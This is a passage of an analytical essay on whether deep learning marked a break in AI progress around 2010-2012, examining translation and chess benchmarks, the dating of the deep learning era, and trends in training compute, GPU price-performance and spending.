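Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures how much a program's wording overlaps with a human translation, from 0 to 1. At a regular international contest, the top score for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the top score for Chinese to English rose from 0.30 to about 0.32. The test texts may have differed in difficulty, but these scores show no sign of a leap. Google switched to neural translation in 2016, and people who compared its output with the old system's clearly preferred it, although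 its BLEU scores did not stand out. If there was a break in translation, it came years after 2012.

Chess is a useful comparison because deep learning reached it too late to affect the ratings examined here. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs from thousands of games they play against one another on standard computers. AI Impacts, in *Historic trends in chess AI*, found no jump of ten years or more in the top rating between 1984 and 2018. The biggest departure from trend was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 rating points that year, enough to score about two thirds of the game points against an opponent at its old rating, so the new computers probably explain a good part of the jump.

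Giraffe, a chess program built around a deep network, appeared only in 2015 and played about as well as the best programs of the late 1990s. Chess is therefore a rough control for the effect of deep learning. If general causes such as cheaper computing had sped up every kind of AI program in 2012, chess ratings should have risen above their trend too. They didn't, which suggests that the change was specific to deep learning and the tasks it suited. Go departed from its own trend in 2015, when AlphaGo arrived.

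The first half of the test, whether other fields broke with their trends, has a mixed result. Progress sped up on tasks that involve sound and images, but not on language or chess. The second half, whether the breaks came together, depends on how close in time they have to be. Progress sped up on digit recognition in 2010, speech recognition in 2011 and ImageNet in 2012. Three breaks within three years form a cluster, but AlexNet came at the end of it.

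### The case for 2010

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) chose 2010 as the start of what they call the Deep Learning Era. They begin with the features people find distinctive about AlexNet: it was a large, deep network, it trained on GPUs, and it did far better than older methods. They then look for earlier systems with the same features.

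Training on GPUs was the oldest of the three. Dean (2022) reports in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that two computer scientists ran a neural network nearly twenty times faster on a GPU in 2004. Sevilla and colleagues point to a 2005 paper on the usefulness of GPUs for large-scale machine learning, and to convolutional networks trained on GPUs by 2006. Before Nvidia's CUDA, this work was awkward because programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. In 2008 Rajat Raina's group reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times over an ordinary processor.

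AlexNet was not the first network of its size or depth either. By 2009 Raina's group had trained a network with 100 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Cireşan's 2010 networks for recognizing handwritten digits had up to nine hidden layers, while AlexNet had eight layers in all.

Sevilla and colleagues cite the results on digits, traffic signs and The Wall Street Journal, and conclude that drastic performance improvements "are not rare in the field". But nearly all their examples are early neural networks of the same family, so they are better evidence that deep learning arrived before 2012 than that machine learning often makes such leaps.

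Schmidhuber has made the claim more forcefully. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he writes that his group's networks were the first deep learners to win official pattern-recognition contests, in 2009, and had won eight by 2012. In his 2021 retrospective on the group's convolutional network DanNet, titled *2011*, he counts four image contest wins in a row from May 2011 to September 2012. He is not a neutral source on his own laboratory, but the contest results are public and the dates are not in dispute.

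The strongest evidence for an earlier start comes from speech, because whole laboratories changed their approach. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Hinton ran a workshop on deep learning for speech, and deep networks began to do well that year on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. By the time the joint paper came out in November 2012, researchers at four leading laboratories agreed that the new approach was better. They had reached that view without AlexNet, which had won only weeks earlier. But speech and vision were not independent, since Hinton helped lead the work in both and the two fields drew on the same ideas and chips.

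Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 partly because, they say, training large models on GPUs was already common by then, but this seems overstated. Dean describes "a handful of researchers" looking into it during the early 2000s, and in 2010 Cireşan and colleagues were asking why nobody had published an attempt to train really big plain networks on MNIST. Still, Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of how fast training compute grew are almost the same whether they start in 2010 or 2012.

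### What AlexNet changed

A method can succeed before most people adopt it. The usual reply to the case for 2010 is that AlexNet brought about the era by persuading a whole field to work on deep learning. Understanding AI, for example, credits AlexNet with starting the boom.

Computer vision supports this reply well. The Swiss group's victories in 2011 were public, and one of the runners-up came from LeCun, who was already well known. Even so, older methods won that year's ImageNet contest, and most vision researchers switched only after AlexNet. The earlier wins were probably less persuasive because the tasks were simpler. A digit or a cropped traffic sign fills a small square image, while an ImageNet photograph can show any of a thousand kinds of object in any position.

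Outside vision the evidence is thinner. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, from June 2014, describes deep networks as a central component of "nearly all state-of-the-art" speech systems. Speech recognition adopted them quickly, but the shift began before AlexNet, so AlexNet can't explain all of it. Speech researchers did borrow network designs from vision. Kuo mentions image classification as one inspiration for the more elaborate networks that speech groups were trying by 2016. The following year's record relied partly on replacing one network design with residual networks, which had proved more effective on ImageNet. Advances in the two fields after 2012 are therefore poor independent confirmation of each other.

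Dean reports that researchers posted more than 32 times as many preprints, or papers released before formal publication, in machine learning categories in 2018 as in 2009. That is about five doublings in nine years, or one every 1.8 years on average. The increase shows a boom, but we can't tell from two endpoints when it began, and steady growth from 2009 would give the same increase. The count also includes machine learning papers that have nothing to do with deep networks, and researchers may have become more likely to post preprints.

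Software also made adoption easier. Theano, a tool that works out a network's gradients automatically, dates from 2010, and Google released TensorFlow in 2015. In 2016 Kuo asked whether speech recognition still needed speech experts, or whether anyone could "simply point a neural net to the audio and transcripts" and let it train. A field can grow very quickly when people can enter it without years of specialist knowledge, whichever contest first drew their attention.

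On balance, the evidence suggests that deep networks began to beat older methods on perception in 2010 and that computer vision researchers came to favor them in 2012. A test for a break in a single series should use the date when deep networks entered the field that series measures, while a test across several fields should search several years on either side of 2011.

### Familiar parts

Much of AlexNet existed before 2012, which raises the question of what the breakthrough was. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, took up this question after rebuilding a network that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989. In *Deep Neural Nets*, he notes that the 1989 paper "reads remarkably modern" apart from its scale. The network had about 1,000 neurons and was trained on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. AlexNet was trained on about 176 times as many images, each far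 larger.

In a follow-up post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy writes that AlexNet's design and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to the LeCun of 1989. He gives much of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to those who built Google Image Search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. In his account, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton did the "final assembly". He calls the many small improvements behind such a success the "dark matter" of progress. A reader replied with the example of James Watt's steam engine, which worked poorly until John Wilkinson adapted a technique for boring cannon to make cylinders that fitted their pistons.

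The other groups' results mostly agree with Karpathy. Cireşan and colleagues set their 2010 record with what they called an "ancient algorithm", and thought that progress in hardware might matter more than in methods. Speech researchers at first believed they had to prepare each layer separately before training the whole network, but Hinton and colleagues report that on Switchboard this preparation lowered the error rate by less than one point. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced neural-network research.

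But the methods, though familiar, were not identical. Dropout, for one, was new. Gradual progress in the parts can also produce a jump in the result, as when a slowly improving method enters a contest late. Karpathy says that automated vision "famously made a leap" in 2012. On this account, AlexNet was a breakthrough in what computers could do and in what researchers believed, much more than in how neural networks work.

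Karpathy finds it hard to name any single thing that anyone could have done to bring AlexNet forward by ten years. The Swiss digit network allows a rough check. It took about five days to train on a 2010 graphics card, which was some 40 times faster than an ordinary processor for this work, so the same run on a processor would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors of the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so in 1998 the run would have taken ten years or more, which made the experiment practically impossible. By the late 2000s a patient researcher with an ordinary computer could have done it, but most people in the field thought that deep networks trained this way would not work.

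## Computing power used in training before and after 2012

Researchers have estimated the training compute of hundreds of AI systems, some from the 1950s. These estimates give a far longer baseline than ImageNet's two early contests and avoid most of the argument over scales. Training compute is therefore a good place to look for a change in AI's growth rate around 2012.

### Estimating a single training run

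OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimates training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. When a paper names the hardware and the training time, OpenAI multiplies the number of chips, their full speed, the training time and the utilisation (the share of full speed achieved).

It usually assumed a utilisation of a third for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors, based on its own experience. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a full speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, so the sum is

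2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

or about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The other method ignores the hardware and counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step is two operations. Training multiplies the cost by three, because going backwards through the network to find the gradients takes about twice as much work as going forwards. With 90 passes through 1.2 million images,

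1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it rounded its inputs less. The two methods agree unusually well here, but for a 2016 system that searched for good network designs, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three for systems since 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones.

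Epoch AI now maintains a much larger database and uses the same two methods. According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers counting operations because that requires no guess about utilisation. It gives every entry a 90% range: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. The entry for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, is speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. When even such reports are missing, Epoch AI estimates the computing power from the model's benchmark scores.

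All these figures cover only the final training run, so the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ figure leaves out Krizhevsky's year of adjusting and retraining. This doesn't affect a growth rate if discarded runs make up a steady share of the total, but papers seldom report enough to check whether they do.

### From about two years to about six months

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered the period from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI laboratory DeepMind published in October 2017. Over those five years, the compute used in the largest well-known training runs grew 300,000-fold, and OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months. In 2019 OpenAI added older results, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. The compute used for these older results doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding hardly showed in the trend.

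The evidence was thin, with 15 systems in the original analysis and ten papers in the addendum. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and fitted exponential trends to different periods. The ranges below are 95% intervals from a bootstrap in which they also multiplied each estimate by a random factor between 0.5 and 2.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
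| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2–31.3 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6–25.0 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0–6.2 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.7 |

Training compute grew nearly four times as fast in the later period, and the early and late ranges do not come close to overlapping. Moving the boundary between the periods from 2010 to 2012 barely changes either rate. After 2009, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. The data for game-playing systems were too scattered to show a clear trend.

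Sevilla and colleagues write that there are "no noticeable discontinuities" in the transition, and their fitted lines roughly support the absence of a jump in the level of computing power if the boundary is 2010. The early line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The later one starts at 10¹⁵, or at 4 × 10¹⁴ if the exceptionally large systems of later years are excluded. The gap equals two to four years of growth at the earlier rate.

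The gap between the two trend lines is larger when the boundary is set at 2012. The early line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one starts between 4 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, a difference of six to eight years of growth at the old pace. Most of this gap probably comes from setting the boundary too late. A single line fitted to 1952–2011 averages two years of fast growth with nearly six decades of slow growth, so it ends too low.

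AlexNet was not an outlier in training compute. In Epoch AI's list of notable systems since 2010, a network from July 2012 that learned visual features without labels used more, at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest system listed for 2010 and 2011 is a neural language model from September 2010, at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. AlexNet used about nine times as much two years later, which puts it 3.5 years ahead of the pre-2010 trend but slightly behind the pace of the years after 2010.

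The language model is a better candidate for a jump. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend line to the systems that had set a record for compute. Up to 2009, compute on that line doubles every 19.9 months, reaching 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The language model used 180 times as much, which puts it 11 or 12 years ahead of the trend, just over AI Impacts' threshold. But the line is based on ten systems whose compute is known only to within a factor of ten. If the true level in 2009 was ten times higher, the jump shrinks to about six years. The jump is therefore hard to call robust, and it happened two years before AlexNet.

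### Thirty-five years ahead of trend

The pre-2010 trend in training compute had reached 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP when faster growth began in 2010. At the old pace, compute would have doubled 6.8 times by 2022, to about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for the later systems, excluding the exceptionally large ones, reaches 2 × 10²² FLOP in 2022, nearly a million times higher.

To express this in years ahead of trend, take the total growth first:

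log₂(2 × 10²² / 2 × 10¹⁴) = log₂(10⁸) ≈ 26.6 doublings

At 21.3 months each, those doublings would have taken 47 years. They took 12, so training compute was about 35 years ahead.

(The paper's summary of its main results gives the end value as 2 × 10¹⁸. That looks like a slip, since a doubling time of 5.7 months from the starting value beside it, 7 × 10¹⁴, leads to about 3 × 10²² by 2022. The more detailed regression results have 2 × 10²².)

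Nearly all of the 35-year lead over the earlier trend built up gradually. Computing power used in training doubled every 5.6 months, so each calendar year brought as much growth as 3.8 years had before, and the lead widened by 2.8 years annually. Over twelve years this added about 34 years, and the small step in 2010 accounts for the rest. No single year came near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

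The 35-year estimate is uncertain. The range for the early doubling time is 16.2 to 31.3 months, which gives anywhere from 24 to 57 years. Starting from the trend through 2011 instead gives 27 years. All of these estimates are much larger than AlexNet's lead over the earlier trend in ImageNet errors, which was six years or less.

### Why 3.4 months became 5.7

Sevilla and colleagues agree with OpenAI about how fast training compute grew before 2012, but not after. OpenAI estimates that it then doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth in a year. Sevilla and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 5.7 months, which is growth by a factor of 4.3 a year.

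The choice of systems explains little of the gap. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the training compute of their 31 systems doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. The period covered matters more, because the last months of 2017 included AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which by the estimates of the time used over ten times as much compute as any earlier system. These two came at the end of the series, which made growth over the whole period look faster.

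Trends fitted to such short windows are unstable. From 2017 to early 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months, so both halves of the period are steeper than the whole, which has a doubling time of 5.7 months. This is possible only because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, which implies a sudden twentyfold drop in compute that did not happen. Time explains less than half of the variation in either window, so both lines fit the data loosely.

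Sevilla and colleagues preferred another explanation, that a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, when big companies began paying for training runs 10 to 100 times larger than usual. The computing power used to train this group doubled every 9.9 months. For the remaining systems, it kept doubling at about the same rate as before, every 5.3 months up to 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards. On this account, OpenAI had fitted a single trend line to both groups.

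They also considered a single trend that slowed after 2017. This was supported by the largest system of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which needed only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. They thought two groups of systems explained the later data better, partly because spending had risen so abruptly. By one estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million.

The split is open to doubt, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a numerical cut-off that reproduced the selection. Cutting any scattered cloud of points along a line parallel to its trend will produce an upper group and a lower group that look like two trends. The researchers tried other cut-offs, which changed the growth rates little, but that doesn't show that the groups are real.

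Newer data weaken the case further. In the data available in 2022, the trend in training compute for record-setting systems seemed to jump more than a thousandfold around September 2015, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's newer, longer list includes a language model from December 2014 that used 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first version of AlphaGo, from October 2015, used 3.8 × 10²⁰, about a quarter more. The 2015 jump had looked like the clearest in the history of training compute, but it may have been a gap in the records.

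The estimates for the AlphaGo programs have changed as well. Epoch AI once described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first systems above 10²³ FLOP. Its newer list has them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least 150 times lower. The list includes no explanation for the revision. These programs learned from games they played against themselves, and simulating those games took most of the computation. The estimates may have changed because that computation can be counted either as training or as producing data.

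This choice alone can account for the disagreement. A 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero means a doubling every 3.3 months. The newer estimates give an increase of about 1,400-fold, or a doubling every 5.8 months. The comparison is rough because OpenAI fitted its 3.4-month figure to all its data points, not just these two, but that figure should no longer be quoted as the doubling time for the deep learning era.

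### The slowdown of 2018 and the latest figures

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for the years since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. The computing power used to train notable systems had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6, doubling about every six months. Epoch AI also replaced the disputed large-scale group with a simpler definition of the frontier, the systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. The computing power used to train those systems grew by a factor of 5.3 a year. Epoch AI recommends "4-5x" a year as a summary of recent growth.

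Epoch AI built its database on the one behind the 2022 paper, which had adopted OpenAI's methods. The three studies are therefore not independent, and their results agree partly because they share data and assumptions. A better test is whether the growth rate predicts the computing power used to train a later model. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of four times a year from there gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

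Growth at the frontier slowed. The frontier grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020, and a line with a bend fits the whole period far better than a straight one. Epoch AI's preferred version bends in 2018, with growth of 4.2-fold a year afterwards. The doubling time lengthened from a little over four months to a little under six.

One possible cause is that researchers were using up a compute overhang. In the early 2010s they ran small experiments although much more computing power was available. Once they learned that bigger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly by borrowing existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large purpose-built clusters, which take longer to assemble. Epoch AI considers this explanation plausible but isn't confident in it. If it is right, some of the fast growth after 2010 was a one-time catch-up that took eight years.

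The details of the slowdown depend heavily on the two AlphaGo programs, which the preferred version leaves out. With them included at their old values, growth after the bend drops to 3.3 times a year. With them excluded and the line allowed to jump as well as bend, the 90% range for the date of the change runs from September 2014 to June 2020.

Training compute for language models grew faster than for other models, by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Language models started from a low level and caught up with the frontier by about 2020, after which compute for the largest of them grew about fivefold a year. Looking only at language models would therefore suggest that rapid growth began later and slowed in 2020, though neither was true of AI as a whole.

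More recent data continue the pattern. Epoch AI's list of 428 systems up to September 2025 gives growth of 4.7 times a year, although the headline above the list gives 4.4. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports growth of five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run on the list, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a billion times AlexNet's total. That is 30 doublings in just under 13 years, or one every 5.1 months.

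The newest estimates are the least certain, because companies now keep their compute secret. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, and that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

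The amount of compute used to train a leading model may now be a poorer guide to its abilities than it once was, and growth in the largest training runs may have slowed without anyone outside the companies knowing. Neither possibility casts doubt on the earlier change, because the data up to 2022 are enough to establish it.

### How reliable is the early trend?

The comparison is weakest for the period before 2010, which has 19 systems in 58 years and estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten. Errors of this size have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate because the period is so long. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, nearly ten orders of magnitude. If the true value was ten times lower at the start and ten times higher at the end, the worst case for the claim that growth was slow, the doubling time would be about 17 months, still three times as long as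 after 2010.

Selection is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* calls the coverage before 2010 "quite sparse", with 215 systems from before then and 3,306 since. Epoch AI found the early systems mainly through textbooks and reviews, but for recent years it also follows the news and company announcements. One of its current criteria for calling a system notable is a training cost of over a million dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive run so far, whichever is greater. This criterion selects systems partly by computing power, the quantity the trend is supposed to measure.

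Training compute varies so much within a single year that a change in which systems are included could easily be mistaken for growth. Among the notable systems of 2022, it ranged from 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than AlexNet's, to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two things suggest that this is not the main explanation. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems by citations, historical importance, performance and use, without a cost rule, and found nearly the same growth rate. Growth also sped up among record-setting systems, whose trend doesn't depend on how many small systems a database includes. That trend rose from 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2009 to 10²⁴ in 2022, about 40 years ahead of its earlier pace. Selection could explain this only if historians had overlooked a training run before 2010 more than ten million times larger than the ones they know about.

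The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. Sevilla and colleagues compared two boundaries, 2010 and 2012, and chose 2010 largely because of what was happening in the field. Epoch AI formally tested for breaks, but only in data from 2010 onwards, so its tests could not detect a break at the start of that period. Neither study reports a search across a wider range of years, such as 2000 to 2015, with an uncertainty interval for the date. A neural network contest in late 2012 can't have caused growth that was already under way in 2010, but 2008 or 2011 would also be defensible dates on these data alone.

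Growth may also have sped up gradually, with no break, as Epoch AI suggests is possible for the longer record. The obvious curve to test is a hyperbola, which would require growth to keep accelerating after 2010. Growth didn't keep accelerating among frontier systems, where a hyperbola fits far worse than a plain exponential, by 37 points of BIC, or 39 without the two AlphaGo programs. Among notable systems generally, the hyperbola is less than three points worse, so the two curves fit about equally well.

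A single hyperbola from 1952 to the present therefore looks unlikely, but the growth rate could still have climbed for some years and then settled. The early record contains one system every three years on average, which is enough to show that growth used to be much slower, but not whether it took one year or ten to speed up.

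## Hardware, spending and algorithms behind the change

Training compute began to grow almost four times as fast around 2010. Better chips are an obvious possible explanation, and people have tracked the price of computing power for much longer than they have tracked image recognition. If chips were responsible, computing power per dollar should also have started growing faster at about the same time.

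### Chips before and after 2012

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a price-performance series for computing that goes back to the nineteenth century. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* gives his average growth rate since 1940 as 55% a year, a doubling every 19 months. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, but about 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote in 2001.

That fast period was over by AlexNet. In the quarter century before 2017, computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* says the latest growth was slower, with no particular sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. Grace (2017), also at AI Impacts, used the theoretical speeds of GPUs and a public collection of benchmark results, and likewise concluded that prices were falling substantially more slowly than before.

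The main study of GPUs is Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2022. Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the GPUs that AI researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though this may only mean that laboratories had started buying better GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu excluded GPUs released before 2006 because they were hard to use for general calculation and their speeds were hard to verify.

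The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The top machine performed 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993, 17.6 quadrillion in November 2012 and 1.74 quintillion in November 2024.

| Series | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1960s and 1970s | more than 2.6 |
| Computing per dollar | 1980–2001 | 1.2 |
| GPU speed per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.5 |
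| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2012 | 1.1 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2012–2024 | 1.8 |

The supercomputer series is the only one here with a doubling time on each side of 2012, and it slowed down. The leader in November 2012, a machine called Titan, got most of its speed from Nvidia GPUs, so supercomputing took up the same kind of chip at about the same time as AI without any lasting acceleration. (These speeds also depend on how many chips a government will pay for, so they are a loose measure of the chips themselves.)

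Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted one straight line to their data on GPU price-performance and did not test for a break. They could have missed a small change in 2012, but not one as large as the change in training compute. If price-performance had doubled every 2.46 years until 2012 and four times as fast afterwards, a dollar in 2021 would have bought about 25,000 times as much speed as in 2012. At the fitted rate, it bought about 13 times as much.

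The faster pace in the 2023–2025 row comes from newer Epoch AI figures, which weight each chip by how much buyers spent on it. They also measure performance differently, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, barely overlaps with the older study's interval, so this is only weak evidence that chips are improving faster now than in the 2010s.

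If GPUs did leave their trend, the most likely dates are 2016 and 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes two design changes from those years. In 2016 Nvidia gave its chips hardware for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but take half the memory. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers. The first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Together the two changes made 16-bit calculations roughly ten times faster. Nvidia aimed both changes at AI, some years after AlexNet, so in this case the AI boom led to the change in the chips.

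Estimates of chip progress depend on the number format. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a tenfold fall in price takes about 17 years for 32-bit operations and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between 32-bit and 16-bit price-performance, and criticised the earlier estimate for one-step operations because it rested on nine data points. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years from 2007 to 2025. But release prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2.5 years, almost the same as Epoch AI's older figure.

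### Switching to a different chip

Researchers can get much more computing power by switching to a type of chip that suits their work better, even if no chip is improving faster than before. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPUs at first made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. At the GPU trend of one doubling every 2.46 years, a 35-fold gain equals more than 12 years of ordinary progress.

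The price-performance of ordinary processors has doubled about every 2.3 years since 1940, nearly the same pace as for GPUs. Switching to GPUs therefore gave AI researchers a one-time jump rather than a faster growth rate. The jump was only in the hardware they used, since gamers had owned these cards for years. Research groups switched at different times between about 2004 and 2012, so the gain across the field was gradual. The 35-fold gain from switching is a little over five doublings, while training compute doubled more than 25 times between 2010 and 2022, so the switch could have helped to start the faster growth but could not have sustained it.

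### A baseline that curves

All these comparisons assume that hardware progress is exponential. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and co-authors questioned this in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011). They examined six long records of how well machines store, transmit and process information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time for all six at conventional significance levels, but could not reject a steadily shrinking doubling time for any of them.

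A curve with that property is

C(t) = A · exp(B · e^(ct))

where C is computing power per dollar and A, B and c are positive constants. Its growth rate is B · c · e^(ct), which itself grows exponentially. Unlike a hyperbola, the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, but it too keeps bending upwards on a logarithmic chart, so it could make a smooth acceleration in hardware look like a kink at 2012.

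GPU progress has not accelerated as the curve predicts. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, fits a curve of this type to the long record and gets a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, less than half of what Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured. The post attributes the gap to their short window, which captures only one type of chip. Progress in each type follows an S-curve, and the long curve emerges as one type replaces another. This may be right, but it means that 15 years of slower growth hardly count as evidence against the curve, which makes the curve difficult to test.

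If AI researchers' budgets had stayed flat from 2010 to 2022 and hardware had improved throughout at the post's rate, the most generous baseline, training compute would have doubled 13 times. It actually doubled about twice as many times, so researchers must also have been using far more hardware.

### More chips, longer runs and more money

OpenAI published the number of chips, their full speed and the training time for several early systems, and assumed a utilisation of a third for each of these four:

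| System | Chips | Speed of each (trillion operations/s) | Days | Compute (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation), 2014 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Xception (images), 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

For the last system, which searched for good network designs, the increase over AlexNet breaks down as

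400 (more chips) × 2.7 (faster chips) × 5.1 (longer run) ≈ 5,400

Because the factors multiply, their contributions are best compared in doublings. Of the 12.4 doublings, 8.6 came from using more chips, 2.4 from the longer run and 1.4, or about a ninth of the growth, from faster chips. For Xception, faster chips accounted for a quarter of the growth, or about 15% if the two GPUs on each of its 60 cards are counted separately. A few systems can't represent the whole field, but OpenAI also concluded from its full set that the main cause was researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

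Longer training runs matter less than these examples suggest. Thompson and colleagues point to NoisyStudent, a 2019 image-recognition system that trained for six days, hardly longer than AlexNet, on about 1,000 of Google's own AI chips.

Using more chips was partly a technical problem. Each chip usually processes part of a batch of examples, and the chips then combine their gradients before adjusting the weights. Adding chips means using bigger batches, and past a certain size a bigger batch barely improves each adjustment. OpenAI reports that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few groups had the software for more, and that large-scale results over the next two years used 10 to 100. After that, methods that worked with huge batches or ran many separate experiments at once raised the limit again.

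Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. After 2012, training compute grew by a factor of 4.3 a year and GPU price-performance by a factor of about 1.33. Dividing the first by the second implies that spending on a typical training run grew by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year, if utilisation and number formats stayed the same. In practice, the use of 16-bit arithmetic accounted for some of the growth in compute, so spending probably grew more slowly than this.

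For half a century before about 2010, the cost of a leading experiment hardly changed, because training compute doubled every 21 months and price-performance, by Nordhaus's measure, doubled every 19. Thompson and colleagues likewise report that hardware improved by a factor of about 50,000 while neural networks' use of computing power grew in proportion, so the cost of running them stayed largely stable. After about 2010, people were prepared to spend more.

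### The compute overhang hypothesis

Spending could have taken off earlier than it did. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the timing to a compute overhang: once it was clear that deep networks improved with scale, researchers could quickly expand their experiments on existing machines, until they ran out of spare ones.

If the hypothesis is right, hardware progress should show no break, training compute should grow faster than price-performance, and the early growth should come mainly from using more chips. The record fits all three predictions. Growth should later slow, at a point that depends more on the size of the experiments than on the date. Growth at the frontier did slow around 2018, while growth for language models, which had started smaller, slowed only around 2020. This is at least compatible with a limit on size.

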